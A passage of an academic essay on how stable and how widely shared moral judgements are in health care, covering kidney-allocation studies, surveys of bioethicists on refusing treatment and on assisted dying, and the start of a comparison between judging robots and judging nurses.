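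A finding about a patient's capacity may not settle what to do. In The Hastings Center's *He Said, "I Want to Live." But He Refused Care*, two clinical ethicists describe Mr. Young, a man in his late 60s with advanced cancer and paranoid schizophrenia. He kept agreeing to a scan and then refusing it when the time came. A psychiatrist found that he lacked the capacity to refuse. The ethicists still advised against forcing him, because his cancer was probably terminal whatever the scan showed, and because involuntary stays in psychiatric hospitals had traumatised him. They recommended that the team win his trust and see whether he would change his mind. He did, and the team accepted his agreement and went ahead with the scan, despite the psychiatrist's finding that he lacked the capacity to refuse it.

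## Whether people and professions give the same answer later

The Lithuanian doctors, the Polish nurses and the ethicists who judged GenEth's cases each gave their answers once. Some would presumably have answered differently two weeks later, but a single survey can't show how many. The best measurements of such changes come from asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

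### The same two patients, up to twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked members of the public to choose between pairs of fictional kidney patients, with 60 pairs in each of ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of the two studies, the patients differed in how many years of life they would gain, how many elderly dependents they had, how long they had waited, how many hours a week they would be able to work, and how much they weighed. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers.

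Three of the six repeated pairs were easy and three were hard. In one easy pair, patient A would gain 20 years of life and patient B only 10. B was also morbidly obese, would not be able to work, and had waited no longer than A. In the closest of the hard pairs, A had waited five years and had a dependent, while B had waited three years and had no dependents but would gain 20 years of life, compared with A's 10.

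The table shows how much people agreed with one another and how consistent each person's own answers were. Stability is the share of a person's answers that favoured the patient they chose more often.

| Repeated pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Hard pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Hard pair 2 (the closest) | 52.9% | 86.4% |
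| Hard pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

The high stability on the easy pairs follows from the high agreement on them. If 99% of answers across all sessions favour one patient, few answers can have changed between sessions. On the hard pairs, we can infer much less about stability from the split between people, because an even split could come from people who always give the same answer or from people who choose at random each time.

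These people answered more consistently than chance, but only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. Someone choosing at random 20 times would average about 59% on this scale, not 50%, because whichever patient they picked more often would count as their choice. The averages and spreads in the study imply that two answers by one person to the same hard pair would differ about 20% of the time, compared with 40% to 50% for answers by two different people.

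*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study with many more people and eight features per patient, including past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart. As in the earlier study, six pairs came up twice per session.

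On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided. Someone who answered at random six to ten times per pair would depart from their usual choice 34% to 38% of the time, so 20% is more than halfway from perfect consistency to guessing. The true figures may be higher, since both studies analysed only the people who kept coming back, who were perhaps more conscientious.

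### Telling noise from a change of mind

A person's answer may change because they clicked carelessly, because the choice was close, or because they reconsidered and now see the matter differently. Keswani and colleagues call the last kind of change "legitimate". They argue that an AI system trained on people's answers should follow legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones, which requires a way to tell them apart.

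Carelessness explains little of the instability that Boerstler and colleagues found. They threw out every session in which a participant failed an attention check. After each choice, a window asked participants to confirm it, and they went back to the choice less than 2% of the time. People also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On the closest pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, against 9.1 for the usual choice. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the instability either, since people were 99% stable on an easy pair that differed in all five features.

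How close the choice was for each person explained more. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave each feature, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. On the hard pairs, people were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer together (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the difference in scores). The researchers estimated the weights partly from answers to the same repeated pairs, which could have inflated the correlation. Keswani and colleagues estimated the weights from only the other pairs and also found that people were less stable on closer choices.

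Keswani and colleagues concluded that instability is "not just 'random noise'". But noise would produce the same pattern. Both teams used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing patient A depends on the difference $d$ between the two priority scores:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The person chooses A 99% of the time if $d = 5$ and 88% of the time if $d = 2$. Someone whose values never changed could therefore give almost perfectly consistent answers on the easy pairs but change their answers on the hard ones about as often as Boerstler's participants did.

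A better test is whether a model fitted to one session predicts distant sessions as accurately as the next one, as it would if people's answers only varied around fixed values. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and found that a person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). For the 153 people who were least stable on both of the study's measures, models trained on the first, third or fourth session also made more mistakes the further ahead they predicted. So some people's way of deciding changed over time, though for most the change was small.

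The people who gave the most consistent answers came to rely more heavily on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they cared about, or they may have been tired after reading eight facts about each of two patients two hundred times. Keswani and colleagues accept that either is possible, and conclude that choices alone can't show why someone changed and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

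Instability made people harder to predict. When the team trained a neural network on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. A language model, GPT-2, trained on everyone's answers together showed a gap of only five points, but it predicted every group worse. Better training can't close the whole gap, because a model must give one answer to a pair that the person answers both ways. Disagreement among ethicists limited GenEth in a similar way. Boerstler and colleagues add that developers depend most on the least stable answers, because hard pairs give the most information about where a person draws the line.

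Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) did ask for reasons. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, they interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation and included two comparisons on which Boerstler's participants had often changed their answers. Four of the 20 changed an opinion while explaining it. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then began to treat them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Two others changed their minds about whether dependents mattered after the interviewer asked for their reasons.

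Four participants wanted to know more about the patients and said this might change their decision. The researchers point out that people may fill in missing facts differently on different occasions. One participant imagined that a patient's dependent was a child, who would be a young adult in ten years' time, and chose that patient, adding, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The description didn't give the dependent's age, so on another day the same participant might have pictured an elderly parent and chosen the other patient. The change would look random in a table of answers, even though the participant would have had a reason each time.

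These conversations show that people can change their opinions for reasons, but not how often they do so when nobody asks them to explain themselves. The team didn't interview anyone again, so the new opinions may not have lasted.

### Sacrificing one person to save five

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) directly tested whether people change their moral judgements for reasons. They used six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people only by causing another person's death. In one, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should act, then rated the same dilemmas about a week later with only the characters' names changed.

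Of the 288 participants, 46% stayed on the same side of the scale, or moved no further than its midpoint, in all six dilemmas. An average of 14% switched sides in each dilemma, ranging from 8% for the surgeon case to 20% for a case about poisonous gas. The ratings from the two weeks had a correlation of 0.66, similar to the retest results for other measures of moral judgement. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, also found that people were about as stable on dilemmas as on general moral statements. The instability therefore doesn't seem limited to unusual cases in which somebody has to die.

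A third round, with 241 of the same people, examined whether reflection explained the changes. Only 19% of the changes of side between the first two rounds came from participants who said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it. People who scored higher for open-mindedness were no more likely to change sides, and two other measures of reflective thinking had weak effects in opposite directions.

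Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also reasoned that a considered change should last. They found that people who had changed sides once had about five times the odds of changing again, and concluded that the changes did not generally persist. I think that conclusion is too strong. About 12% of judgements changed sides between the second and third rounds, so five times the odds would mean very roughly a third of the people who had changed sides did so again. Most of the changes may well have lasted another week. That wouldn't show that reasons caused them, since people might have remembered their latest answer, but it makes this test less decisive than the participants' own reports.

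The study didn't include ethicists. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite evidence that some irrelevant influences on the public's moral judgements also affect professional philosophers, which gives some reason to doubt that ethicists' judgements are much more stable. Nobody knows whether the four outsiders in GenEth's test would have split 2–2 on the same six dilemmas a week later.

### The missing retest of refusals

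We can't tell from the kidney studies how often doctors change their answers about refusals of treatment. Allocating a kidney is a contested choice between patients, because another patient who needs it will go without. A refusal usually concerns only one patient's treatment, and the law and professional codes already settle part of the question. Doctors who know that they may not override a patient with capacity can give the same answer every time without weighing anything. Participants in the kidney studies had no such rule to follow, and they were members of the public who would never have to make the decision.

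There appears to be no published study in which the same clinicians judged the same refusals twice. The closest substitutes are retests of questionnaires about general attitudes. *Measuring Staff Attitudes to Coercion in Poland* reports how consistently 27 people answered 15 statements about coercion in mental health care. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for answers that nearly match, was 0.83 for the statement that patients without insight require coercion, but only 0.47 for the statement that coercion is a declaration of failure by the service.

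Retest results vary widely between other questionnaires about health care ethics. *Psychometrics assessment of ethical decision-making around end-of-life care scale for adolescents* reports a correlation of 0.93 between the total scores of 80 health care professionals tested twice, two weeks apart. *The development and validation of the Ethical Sensitivity Questionnaire for Nursing Students* reports only 0.42 for a retest of 55 people, and 0.41 for the part on respect for individuals. The samples are too small and the questionnaires too different to show how stable clinicians' ethical attitudes are in general.

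We couldn't learn much about refusals even from the high figures. A total score adds up many answers, so opposite changes can cancel out. A nurse could also agree both times that coercion violates a patient's integrity but change her mind about whether to go back to the man who refuses his antibiotic.

For one of the two questions about refusals, however, researchers may not need a proper retest. Suppose 97 of 100 doctors reject overriding a patient with capacity, and 97 of the same 100 reject it a month later. At most six of them can have changed their minds, three in each direction. When a group gives nearly the same unanimous answer at both dates, the totals are enough to show that few of its members changed their minds. But if the doctors are divided on whether to accept a refusal or persist, the totals can stay the same even when many of them change their minds, so researchers would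 have to match each doctor's two answers.

If judgements about refusals resemble judgements about kidneys in this respect, doctors' answers will be very stable on overriding and less stable on persisting, where the considerations are often closely balanced. This prediction would be fairly easy to test by sending the same vignettes to the same doctors twice.

### How American doctors reversed themselves

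Two weeks is long enough to show whether individuals change their answers, but too short to show a change across a profession. The clearest example of such a change is in whether doctors would tell patients that they have cancer. In 1961, Oken found that 90% of US surgeons wouldn't routinely discuss the diagnosis with the patient, according to *Talking to patients about cancer*, an editorial in the BMJ. In 1977, Novack and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital, as reported in *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979). Of the 264 who replied, 97% preferred to tell the patient.

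Only 38% of the staff replied, so the true change may have been smaller. It still can't have been small, because even if every doctor who didn't reply had preferred not to tell, about 37% of the 699 would have preferred to tell, compared with at most 10% of Oken's respondents. The two surveys also reached different doctors, and Oken's all worked at a single Chicago hospital. A difference between hospitals could account for some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of a change from 90% preferring not to tell to 97% preferring to tell.

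The surveys can't show whether individual doctors changed their minds or younger doctors replaced those who held the old view. Both probably happened in the 16 years between them. Either way, a lasting rule based on the 1961 answer would have enforced a policy that nearly all the doctors in the later survey rejected.

The change didn't reach every country at the same time. In a 1993 survey of European gastroenterologists, nearly 60% still didn't routinely tell patients they had cancer unless the patient asked. In the early 1990s, people who surveyed only American or only European doctors might have come to opposite conclusions about what most doctors think.

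### Agreement from reasons and agreement from habit

Agreement can be stable because people have good reasons for it that still hold, or because each generation of doctors learns the practice from the last and no one challenges it. The percentages may be the same in both cases, but habitual agreement can collapse once people start to question it.

A long history doesn't show that an agreement rests on reasons. According to the BMJ editorial, the French physician Samuel de Sorbière considered telling patients the truth in 1672 but thought it might seriously jeopardise medical practice. By the editorial's account, the profession had avoided telling patients the truth for centuries. American doctors then abandoned this habit in less than two decades.

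Asking doctors why they hold a view is of limited help. In both 1961 and 1977, doctors gave clinical experience as the main basis for their policy, and Novack and colleagues observed that this experience had led to opposite policies in the two surveys. One explanation is that experience tends to confirm whatever a doctor already does. A doctor who never tells patients that they have cancer doesn't find out how they would take the news. The doctors in 1977 put more emphasis on their medical school and hospital training than those in 1961 did, but doctors can pick up habits in training as easily as good arguments.

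Confidence is no better a guide. The doctors in 1977 rated themselves less likely to change their policy or be swayed by research than their predecessors had rated themselves. Yet Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors were still relying on "emotion-laden personal conviction" rather than properly designed studies. The new policy can still be right, because there are good moral reasons to tell patients the truth about their own bodies, even if the doctors who chose the better answer may have done so partly out of habit. But 97% agreement, even among very confident doctors, is not by itself evidence that they had thought the question through.

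Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two kinds of agreement with an ordinary survey at one date, but they could do better by varying the cases. Suppose that doctors say they conceal a diagnosis because the truth would take away the patient's hope. Researchers could then describe a patient who has already guessed that he is dying and wants to provide for his children. If hope is the doctors' real reason, many of them should now tell him. If they still refuse, they have some other reason, which may be habit. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest another method, which is to give people arguments against their judgements and see whether they change their minds. An answer that most people keep after reading the best objections is more likely to last than one they have never had to defend, although people can be stubborn about habits too.

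The ethicists the Andersons relied on pass a version of the first test. They would accept the religious man's refusal of the antibiotic but would try again to persuade the frightened man, so their answer varies with the patient's autonomy, which is the reason they give for it. The Lithuanian doctors are harder to judge, because only a second survey, years later, could show whether the older doctors became paternalistic with age or were trained to be.

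The doctors who kept cancer diagnoses secret may also have agreed so easily because nobody else had a say. The BMJ editorial notes that what is comfortable for clinicians isn't necessarily what patients want, and both American surveys asked only doctors. A survey in 1961 that also asked patients might have shown that they didn't share the doctors' apparent consensus.

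## Why some health care questions are settled and others disputed

When nearly everyone in a group gives the same answer to a question, the question may be easy, or the group's members may think alike. Researchers can start to tell which explanation is right by asking the same people many questions. Two teams recently did this with bioethicists, and both found very wide support for a patient's right to refuse treatment and deep divisions on some other subjects.

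### What bioethicists agree about

Leah Pierson and colleagues (2024) contacted 1,713 people in the United States for the Views in Bioethics Survey, and 824 (48%) replied. All spent at least a fifth of their time on bioethics. They had also spoken at a recent conference of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities or had a post in a US training programme.

*Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists* (Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala, 2024) reports that respondents agreed most widely that a clinician may not give life-saving care to an adult with decision-making capacity who has refused it. The table shows how many respondents considered some other practices ethically permissible.

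| Practice | Permissible |
|---|---|
| Abortion | 87% |
| Selecting embryos on the basis of somewhat painful medical conditions | 82% |
| Trading off human welfare against animal welfare | 70% |
| Helping patients to end their own lives at their request | 59% |
| Selecting embryos by traits such as eye colour | 22% |
| Paying people for organs such as kidneys | 15% |

Few respondents would allow organ payments, which is also a sign of agreement. Of these practices, assisted dying came closest to an even split. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, also lists payments to blood donors among the questions that divided the respondents.

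Räsänen and his colleagues had run a survey of their own, in which 200 scholars rated 60 statements. They had invited authors and editors from bioethics journals, probably including many outside the United States. 95% agreed that patients should be allowed to refuse treatment that would benefit them, and 73.5% agreed that voluntary active euthanasia is morally permissible. Other statements divided them much more:

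| Statement, in short | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion is permissible | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| Disability is a mere difference, not a medical condition | 26.5% | 61.5% |
| Research on chimpanzees and other great apes is permissible | 33% | 52% |
| Trans women should be allowed to compete in women's sports | 28% | 44% |
| Puberty blockers should be allowed for children with gender dysphoria | 35% | 33.5% |

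Overriding a capable patient's refusal therefore looks like a consensus domain among bioethicists, a type of decision on which nearly everyone asked gives the same answer to the same cases. Assisted dying looks like a contested domain, on which informed people still disagree after considering the same facts. Neither team asked when staff should try again to change a patient's mind, so the surveys don't show whether bioethicists agree about that.

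### How much depends on who answers

Some of the agreement comes from the choice of respondents. *At the Table or On the Menu* (Cranston, 2024), a hostile review for a Christian medical association, reports that 87% of respondents to the American survey described themselves as liberal, compared with 25% of the US public. In a commentary published alongside *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion* (Gregg, 2024), the physician Bernard Lo pointed out that few of the about 27,000 clinical ethics consultants in hospitals were eligible for the survey. Many who work for religious institutions were ineligible. Lo thought the survey had probably underestimated strong opposition to abortion, embryo selection and assisted dying.

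In the second survey, 75% of the theists disagreed that voluntary euthanasia is permissible, but only 3.7% of the atheists did. Only 26.5% of all respondents did not agree that it is permissible, so at most about a third of them can have been theists. If half the sample had been theists and half atheists, about 39% would have disagreed.

Religion can't divide people nearly as sharply over refusals. If everyone else answered the abortion question as the atheists did, about a fifth of the respondents were theists. Only 5% of all respondents did not agree with the right to refuse, so even if all of them were theists, about three quarters of the theists agreed with it. A more religious panel would probably have been much more divided over euthanasia but only a little more over refusals.

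Schonfeld (2024), the society's president, wrote in *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey* that the results hardly surprised her, since members complain every year that the conference covers the same old things. She also noted that the published analysis covered only 515 respondents. Some members want the society to turn majority opinions into official positions, but she opposed this because members who disagree would lose equal standing to say so. Pierson and colleagues themselves warned that consensus on a topic "does not necessarily mean it is rightly settled".

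### The public and other countries

About half of the US public accepts assisted dying, as does a small majority of the bioethicists. The two groups differ more on other questions. Gregg reports that half the public supports paying for organs, and that the public would give younger patients priority for ventilators and vaccines, whereas bioethicists generally think preventing a death is equally important at any age.

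Abortion seems to divide bioethicists and the public most, but the two groups were asked different questions. Bioethicists were asked whether abortion was permissible, and 87% said it was. Among the public, 7% called it always morally acceptable and another 24% called it acceptable in most cases. Someone who accepts abortion in only a few circumstances could have answered yes to the bioethicists' question, so the disagreement is smaller than the difference between 87% and 31%. Kusterbeck reported for Relias Media that Pierson and colleagues compared bioethicists with the public only where comparable data existed.

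Professionals in different countries can also disagree about one question much more than about another. *Bioethical differences between drug addiction treatment professionals*, a comparison of 246 specialists in Russia with 92 elsewhere, gives these levels of support:

| Practice | Russia | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Legal euthanasia for a terminally ill patient who has consulted a committee of doctors | 41.5% | 69.6% |
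| Early abortion at the woman's request | 77.7% | 95.7% |

Majorities in both the Russian and foreign groups supported early abortion, though the Russian majority was smaller. Only the foreign group had a majority for euthanasia, even though the question described a dying patient and required doctors to be consulted. The foreign group was small and may not represent any particular country. Still, the difference resembles the earlier one between American and European doctors over telling patients they have cancer.

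### Refusing treatment and asking for death

A patient who refuses a transfusion and a patient who asks for a lethal drug can both appeal to autonomy. In *Refusals and Requests*, Davis and Mathison compare a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood she needs to survive with a man who asks for a fatal dose of a sedative because he believes that continuing to live would conflict with his values. Both understand what will happen and decide freely.

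Davis and Mathison write that most bioethicists would respect the woman's refusal but think it wrong to grant the man's request. The surveys give some reason to doubt the second claim, because majorities in both accepted some form of assisted death. But neither survey's question described the patient, so respondents may have pictured someone in the last weeks of a painful illness. They might have answered differently about a man whose only stated reason is his values.

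Their argument for consistency starts with the woman's refusal of blood. Her autonomy favours withholding it, and her well-being favours giving it. If doctors should withhold it, autonomy must outweigh well-being. The man's request brings the same two values into conflict, so autonomy should outweigh well-being there too, unless something about a request makes autonomy less important or well-being more important. A doctor therefore shouldn't refuse him merely because the drug would harm him.

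They allow that a doctor might decline such a request because resources are limited or because she is entitled to decide what she herself will do. They also accept that overriding the woman's refusal would be worse than turning the man down. But they reject a doctor's deciding for the man that death would be too harmful, when the same doctor wouldn't decide that for the woman.

One objection is that the doctor who grants the request kills the man, while the doctor who withholds blood only lets the woman die. Davis and Mathison answer that punching someone is normally worse than letting another person punch him, but not if he has agreed to a boxing match. Likewise, they argue, giving the man the drug is not a wrongful harm, because he requested it.

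The example shows only that consent can make a punch permissible. If a stranger asks you to hit him, you may perhaps do so without wronging him, but you certainly don't wrong him by walking away. Davis and Mathison need more than the patient's consent to show that a doctor has a strong reason to grant the request.

The woman's refusal is a claim against interference, which everyone can respect at the same time by leaving her alone. The man is claiming assistance. He needs a particular person to do something for him, so he needs a reason why that person should. *Medical Futility and Physician Assisted Death* (Jecker, 2023) describes a patient's autonomy as a right to choose among medically appropriate treatments or to reject them all, but not as a right to "treatment on demand".

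Jecker nevertheless defends assisted dying for terminally ill patients who are close to death, citing doctors' responsibility to their patients and medicine's aim of helping people die peacefully. One can therefore deny that autonomy alone entitles a patient to assistance and still think that a doctor may, or even should, provide it. Davis and Mathison deny that the distinction between the two kinds of claim is a reason to rank autonomy below well-being. They are right that the distinction doesn't show that death would be too harmful for the man. But it can explain why the woman's decision is enough on its own and his isn't, without ranking the values differently.

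Ventilators make the distinction harder to apply, because a patient who wants hers removed is asking a doctor to act. Davis and Mathison prefer to call this a request, which would mean that doctors already have to grant some requests that lead to death. It is more natural to say that she has withdrawn her consent to what the machine is doing to her body. The doctor has to act only because an intervention is already under way, whereas the man who wants the sedative has no such intervention to stop.

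Many bioethicists seem to think that doctors may provide assisted death but needn't. In the second survey, 73.5% considered voluntary euthanasia permissible and 81% said that staff should be free to refuse to take part on grounds of conscience, so at least 54.5% must have held both views. The claim that clinicians may help patients die is also weaker than the claim that patients are entitled to that help. More respondents would probably have disagreed if Pierson and colleagues had asked about entitlement.

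Requests for treatment are also disputed, even when the patient wants to live. In a transcript from the President's Council on Bioethics, a speaker described broad consensus on what to do when a capable patient refuses treatment, but very little on what to do when doctors refuse a patient's request for it. If a family wants a ventilator kept on and the doctors consider it futile, the patient's wish to stay alive doesn't settle whether staff must continue. This suggests that assisted dying is disputed partly because the patient is asking for someone's help, and not only because the patient wants to die.

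### What people disagree about when they disagree

Ethicists' disagreements can be about features, degrees or weights, the three sources that Anderson and Anderson wanted GenEth to tell apart.

A patient's age is an example of a disputed feature. Two people deciding which patient gets a ventilator may both know that one patient is 25 and the other is 70. One decision-maker thinks age matters because the younger patient could live much longer, while the other thinks it should play no part. Knowing the patients' ages more precisely wouldn't bring the decision-makers closer to agreement.

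People can agree on how much a patient's decision-making capacity matters and still disagree about how much of it the patient has. Relias Media's *Medical Providers' Views Vary on Refusals of Life-Sustaining Treatment* describes a survey of 714 medical providers in which behavioural health staff questioned patients' capacity to refuse life-sustaining treatment more often than surgeons did, although the researcher had expected behavioural health staff to be more sympathetic to refusals. Both groups could still give capacity the same weight.

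Pierson and colleagues asked an unusually direct question about how people weigh chimpanzee lives against human lives: how many chimpanzee deaths, up to 1,000, would it be acceptable to cause to prevent one expected human death? The median answer was 14. Two respondents who care about both chimpanzees and people could easily have answered 2 and 200. They would then disagree about whether a treatment that would save one person but kill 50 chimpanzees was acceptable, even if they agreed on all the facts about it.

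A verdict on a single case often can't show which kind of disagreement is behind it. One example is the man who refuses an antibiotic because of an irrational fear of drugs. His autonomy difference of −2 only just meets the minimum in the Andersons' rule for trying again. An ethicist who would accept his refusal might think he is more autonomous, which would make the difference −3. Or she might agree with the score but want a minimum of −1, so that staff need a clearer failure of autonomy before they persist. Either change excludes him, so an interviewer would have to ask about the score and the rule separately.

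Abortion is difficult to classify for another reason. Opponents may say that a fetus is a person whose death is a grave harm, while supporters say that no person exists yet. One could classify this as a dispute about whether a feature is present, how much moral status a fetus has, or how much weight its interests carry. The Andersons' three categories help people identify the source of a disagreement only once they agree on how to describe the case.

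### Harm, scarcity, moral status, facts and law

Harm to a third party can produce agreement when nearly everyone thinks it decisive. In the second survey, 83.5% accepted a moral duty to be vaccinated, which is largely a duty to other people. Assisted dying primarily concerns one patient, yet it divided bioethicists much more. The Polish nurses agreed more about refusing blood for a child than for an adult, probably because most of them thought that parents may not make such a sacrifice on a child's behalf. Refusals and research on great apes do fit a simpler pattern, in which people agree when a decision affects only the patient and disagree when it affects others.

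Scarcity explains a narrower group of disputes. It fits the hard choices between kidney patients, on which the public's answers were divided and unstable. The bioethicists' disagreement with the public about age also concerned scarce ventilators and vaccines. But scarcity doesn't explain disputes about patients' requests to die or about giving great apes more protection in research, because neither involves rationing a limited supply. In the second survey, 83% agreed that the United States should adopt universal health care, although people who share that goal can still disagree about which treatments to pay for first.

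Disputed moral status better explains disagreement about abortion and animals. More than half of US adults say the statement that personhood begins at conception describes their view very or somewhat well, and the public is divided over abortion. Two thirds of the bioethicists placed the beginning of personhood at viability or later, and 87% accepted abortion, so at least about a fifth must have accepted abortion without placing personhood that late. They might believe that a fetus becomes a person before viability but that early abortions are permissible, or that a woman needn't sustain another person with her body. People can therefore disagree about moral status and still give the same answer about abortion. Moral status also can't explain disagreement over assisted dying, since the patient's personhood is not in dispute.

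Uncertain facts probably contribute to the dispute over puberty blockers, since respondents could reasonably want to know more about the drugs' effects. In the survey, 31.5% said they couldn't answer or didn't know enough about the issue. But 28% chose the same option for the statement that trans women are real women, which no drug trial could settle. Because Räsänen and his colleagues combined "cannot say" with "not familiar enough", we can't tell which respondents lacked information and which had plenty but were undecided. Uncertain facts explain even less of the dispute over blindness. Nearly all the American respondents called blindness a disadvantage, but 59% thought it would still be one in a justly designed society, while 40% thought it was one only because society is unjust.

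Law may explain the agreement about refusals. The speaker at the President's Council credited it to a line of court cases. Once judges have ruled, hospitals write policies, medical schools teach them, and later doctors learn the answer before they meet a difficult patient. The same might happen with assisted dying. *Healthcare professionals’ attitudes towards euthanasia in the Balearic Islands*, a survey of staff working under an assisted dying law, found that 92.6% supported providing euthanasia in the public health system and 66.4% thought a patient's request should take priority over a professional's conscientious objection. Many of these staff therefore seem to regard euthanasia as something patients are entitled to.

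A single survey can't show that the law changed anyone's mind. Perhaps the islands' staff already supported euthanasia, or opponents were less willing to answer. Agreement also doesn't always follow the law. Most bioethicists in the second survey (85.5%) rejected the death penalty, although it is lawful in parts of the United States. The Lithuanian doctors were divided despite a clear law, perhaps partly because a law can't settle which patients have capacity.

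None of the five explanations accounts for the whole pattern. Some of the contrast may come from how the questions were worded. Pierson and colleagues specified an adult with capacity when they asked about refusals, but said only that a patient requests help when they asked about assisted dying. As Cranston noted, some people may accept assisted dying only in particular circumstances. A respondent who would allow it only for terminally ill patients could have answered yes or no. Wording can't explain the whole contrast either, because the second survey's statement about refusals didn't mention capacity and still got 95% support.

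### The same answer for different reasons

One theory is that everyone serious about morality accepts a small set of norms, called the common morality, such as not harming others and helping those in need. The four principles of Beauchamp and Childress could be such norms. On this theory, people from different cultures and professions should agree about the norms, and about cases where only one norm applies or one clearly outweighs the rest. They should disagree when norms conflict and none clearly outweighs the others, or when it is unclear how a norm applies.

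The theory fits the agreement that capable patients may refuse treatment. It fits assisted dying less well, because it doesn't determine in advance whether respect for autonomy clearly outweighs the duty not to kill. If supporters call every disputed case a close conflict, no survey could count against the theory. To test it, they would need to identify the close conflicts before seeing the survey answers.

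A critic can reply that the supposedly common norms are either too vague to guide anyone or specific to particular traditions. Nearly everyone may accept that harm is bad, yet theists and atheists disagree about whether a requested death is a harm. On this view, agreement should depend heavily on who answers, and should shrink as a panel includes more religions, countries and political opinions. The answers on euthanasia fit that prediction well. The answers on refusals are better evidence for a common norm, but both surveys reached people who read the same journals and attend similar conferences, and most of the emergency staff in Riyadh didn't extend the right to refuse treatment to patients whose lives were in danger. To choose between the theories, researchers would have to ask very different groups about the same refusals and specify the patient's capacity and the danger in each case.

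People might also agree on cases without agreeing on principles. The American respondents followed several ethical theories, including consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rights. Yet Cranston quotes Pierson and colleagues as finding "relative consensus among bioethicists on many ethics issues." Similarly, nearly everyone called blindness a disadvantage, though they disagreed about why. The Andersons' method depends on something similar, since it learns a principle from cases that people can agree on without first accepting that principle.

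If agreement works this way, it should be strongest for concrete cases that closely resemble one everybody already accepts, and weaker for cases that resemble it only in some respects. People's theories shouldn't matter much for the clear cases but should matter more as cases become less familiar. Pierson and colleagues found that bioethicists' normative commitments predicted their views on particular issues, so theories matter for at least some issues.

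Ethicists agree more about refusals than requests. The best explanation seems to be that their different reasons all support respecting a refusal but lead to different answers about a request. One ethicist may respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion because a person's own decision outweighs her well-being. Another may respect it because nobody may put anything into her body without permission. A third may think that patients usually know their own interests best and that people would avoid hospitals if doctors could treat them by force. All three would withhold the blood, so a survey would show them agreeing. When a man asks for a lethal drug, the first has a strong reason to help him, the second has no reason to object or to help, and the third will want to know how legalising assisted dying would affect other patients.

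The three ethicists could also disagree about whether a doctor should keep arguing with the Jehovah's Witness after she refuses. The first may object if the doctor keeps pressing her once her decision is settled. The second would object only if the doctor touched or restrained her, because arguing puts nothing into her body. The third would probably accept a second conversation that might correct a mistake, but object to a tenth that might drive her away. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people why they would not override a refusal, and then how often they would raise the subject again. If the explanation is right, people's reasons should predict how often they would raise it, even among people who all agree that staff may not treat her by force.

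## Whether people judge a machine's persistence as they judge a nurse's

People who disagree about whether a nurse should keep arguing with a patient might still agree about whether a robot should. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson claimed that people are more likely to agree about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another. Their Ethical Turing Test gives this a little support, because the ethicists disagreed most about whether a health care worker should try again to change a patient's mind, and less in the three domains better suited to machines. But those domains also posed different dilemmas, so the type of agent may have made no difference. A proper test would use the same cases and change only whether a person or a machine acts.

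### Lower approval and closer agreement

Suppose ten people use a scale from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) to rate a nurse who medicates a patient by force, and ten others rate a robot that does the same. The table gives one set of ratings for the nurse and two possible sets for the robot.

| | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | five 2s, five 6s | 4 | 2 |
| Robot, first possibility | five 1s, five 5s | 3 | 2 |
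| Robot, second possibility | ten 3s | 3 | 0 |

People approve of the robot less than of the nurse in both sets, by one point on average. In the first set, they are as divided about the robot as about the nurse. They agree more about the robot in the second set, as the Andersons' claim predicts.

If people answer yes or no, lower approval can either raise or lower how much they agree. When approval drops from 50% for the nurse to 20% for the robot, the chance that two people picked at random agree rises from 50% to 68%. When approval drops from 80% to 50%, that chance falls from 68% to 50%.

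Vanderelst, Jorgenson and Willems (2023) used surveys in *Are Robots to be Created in Our Own Image?* to examine whether people hold robots and humans to the same ethical standards, which could be answered by comparing average ratings. In an invitation to another survey, about care robots, Vanderelst and Willems were interested in how much people's answers varied. They wrote that if most people agreed on how a robot should weigh its priorities, it might be possible to design one with agreed ethical behaviour, but that if answers varied widely, users might have to adjust the robot substantially first.

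### A robot nurse ordered to use force

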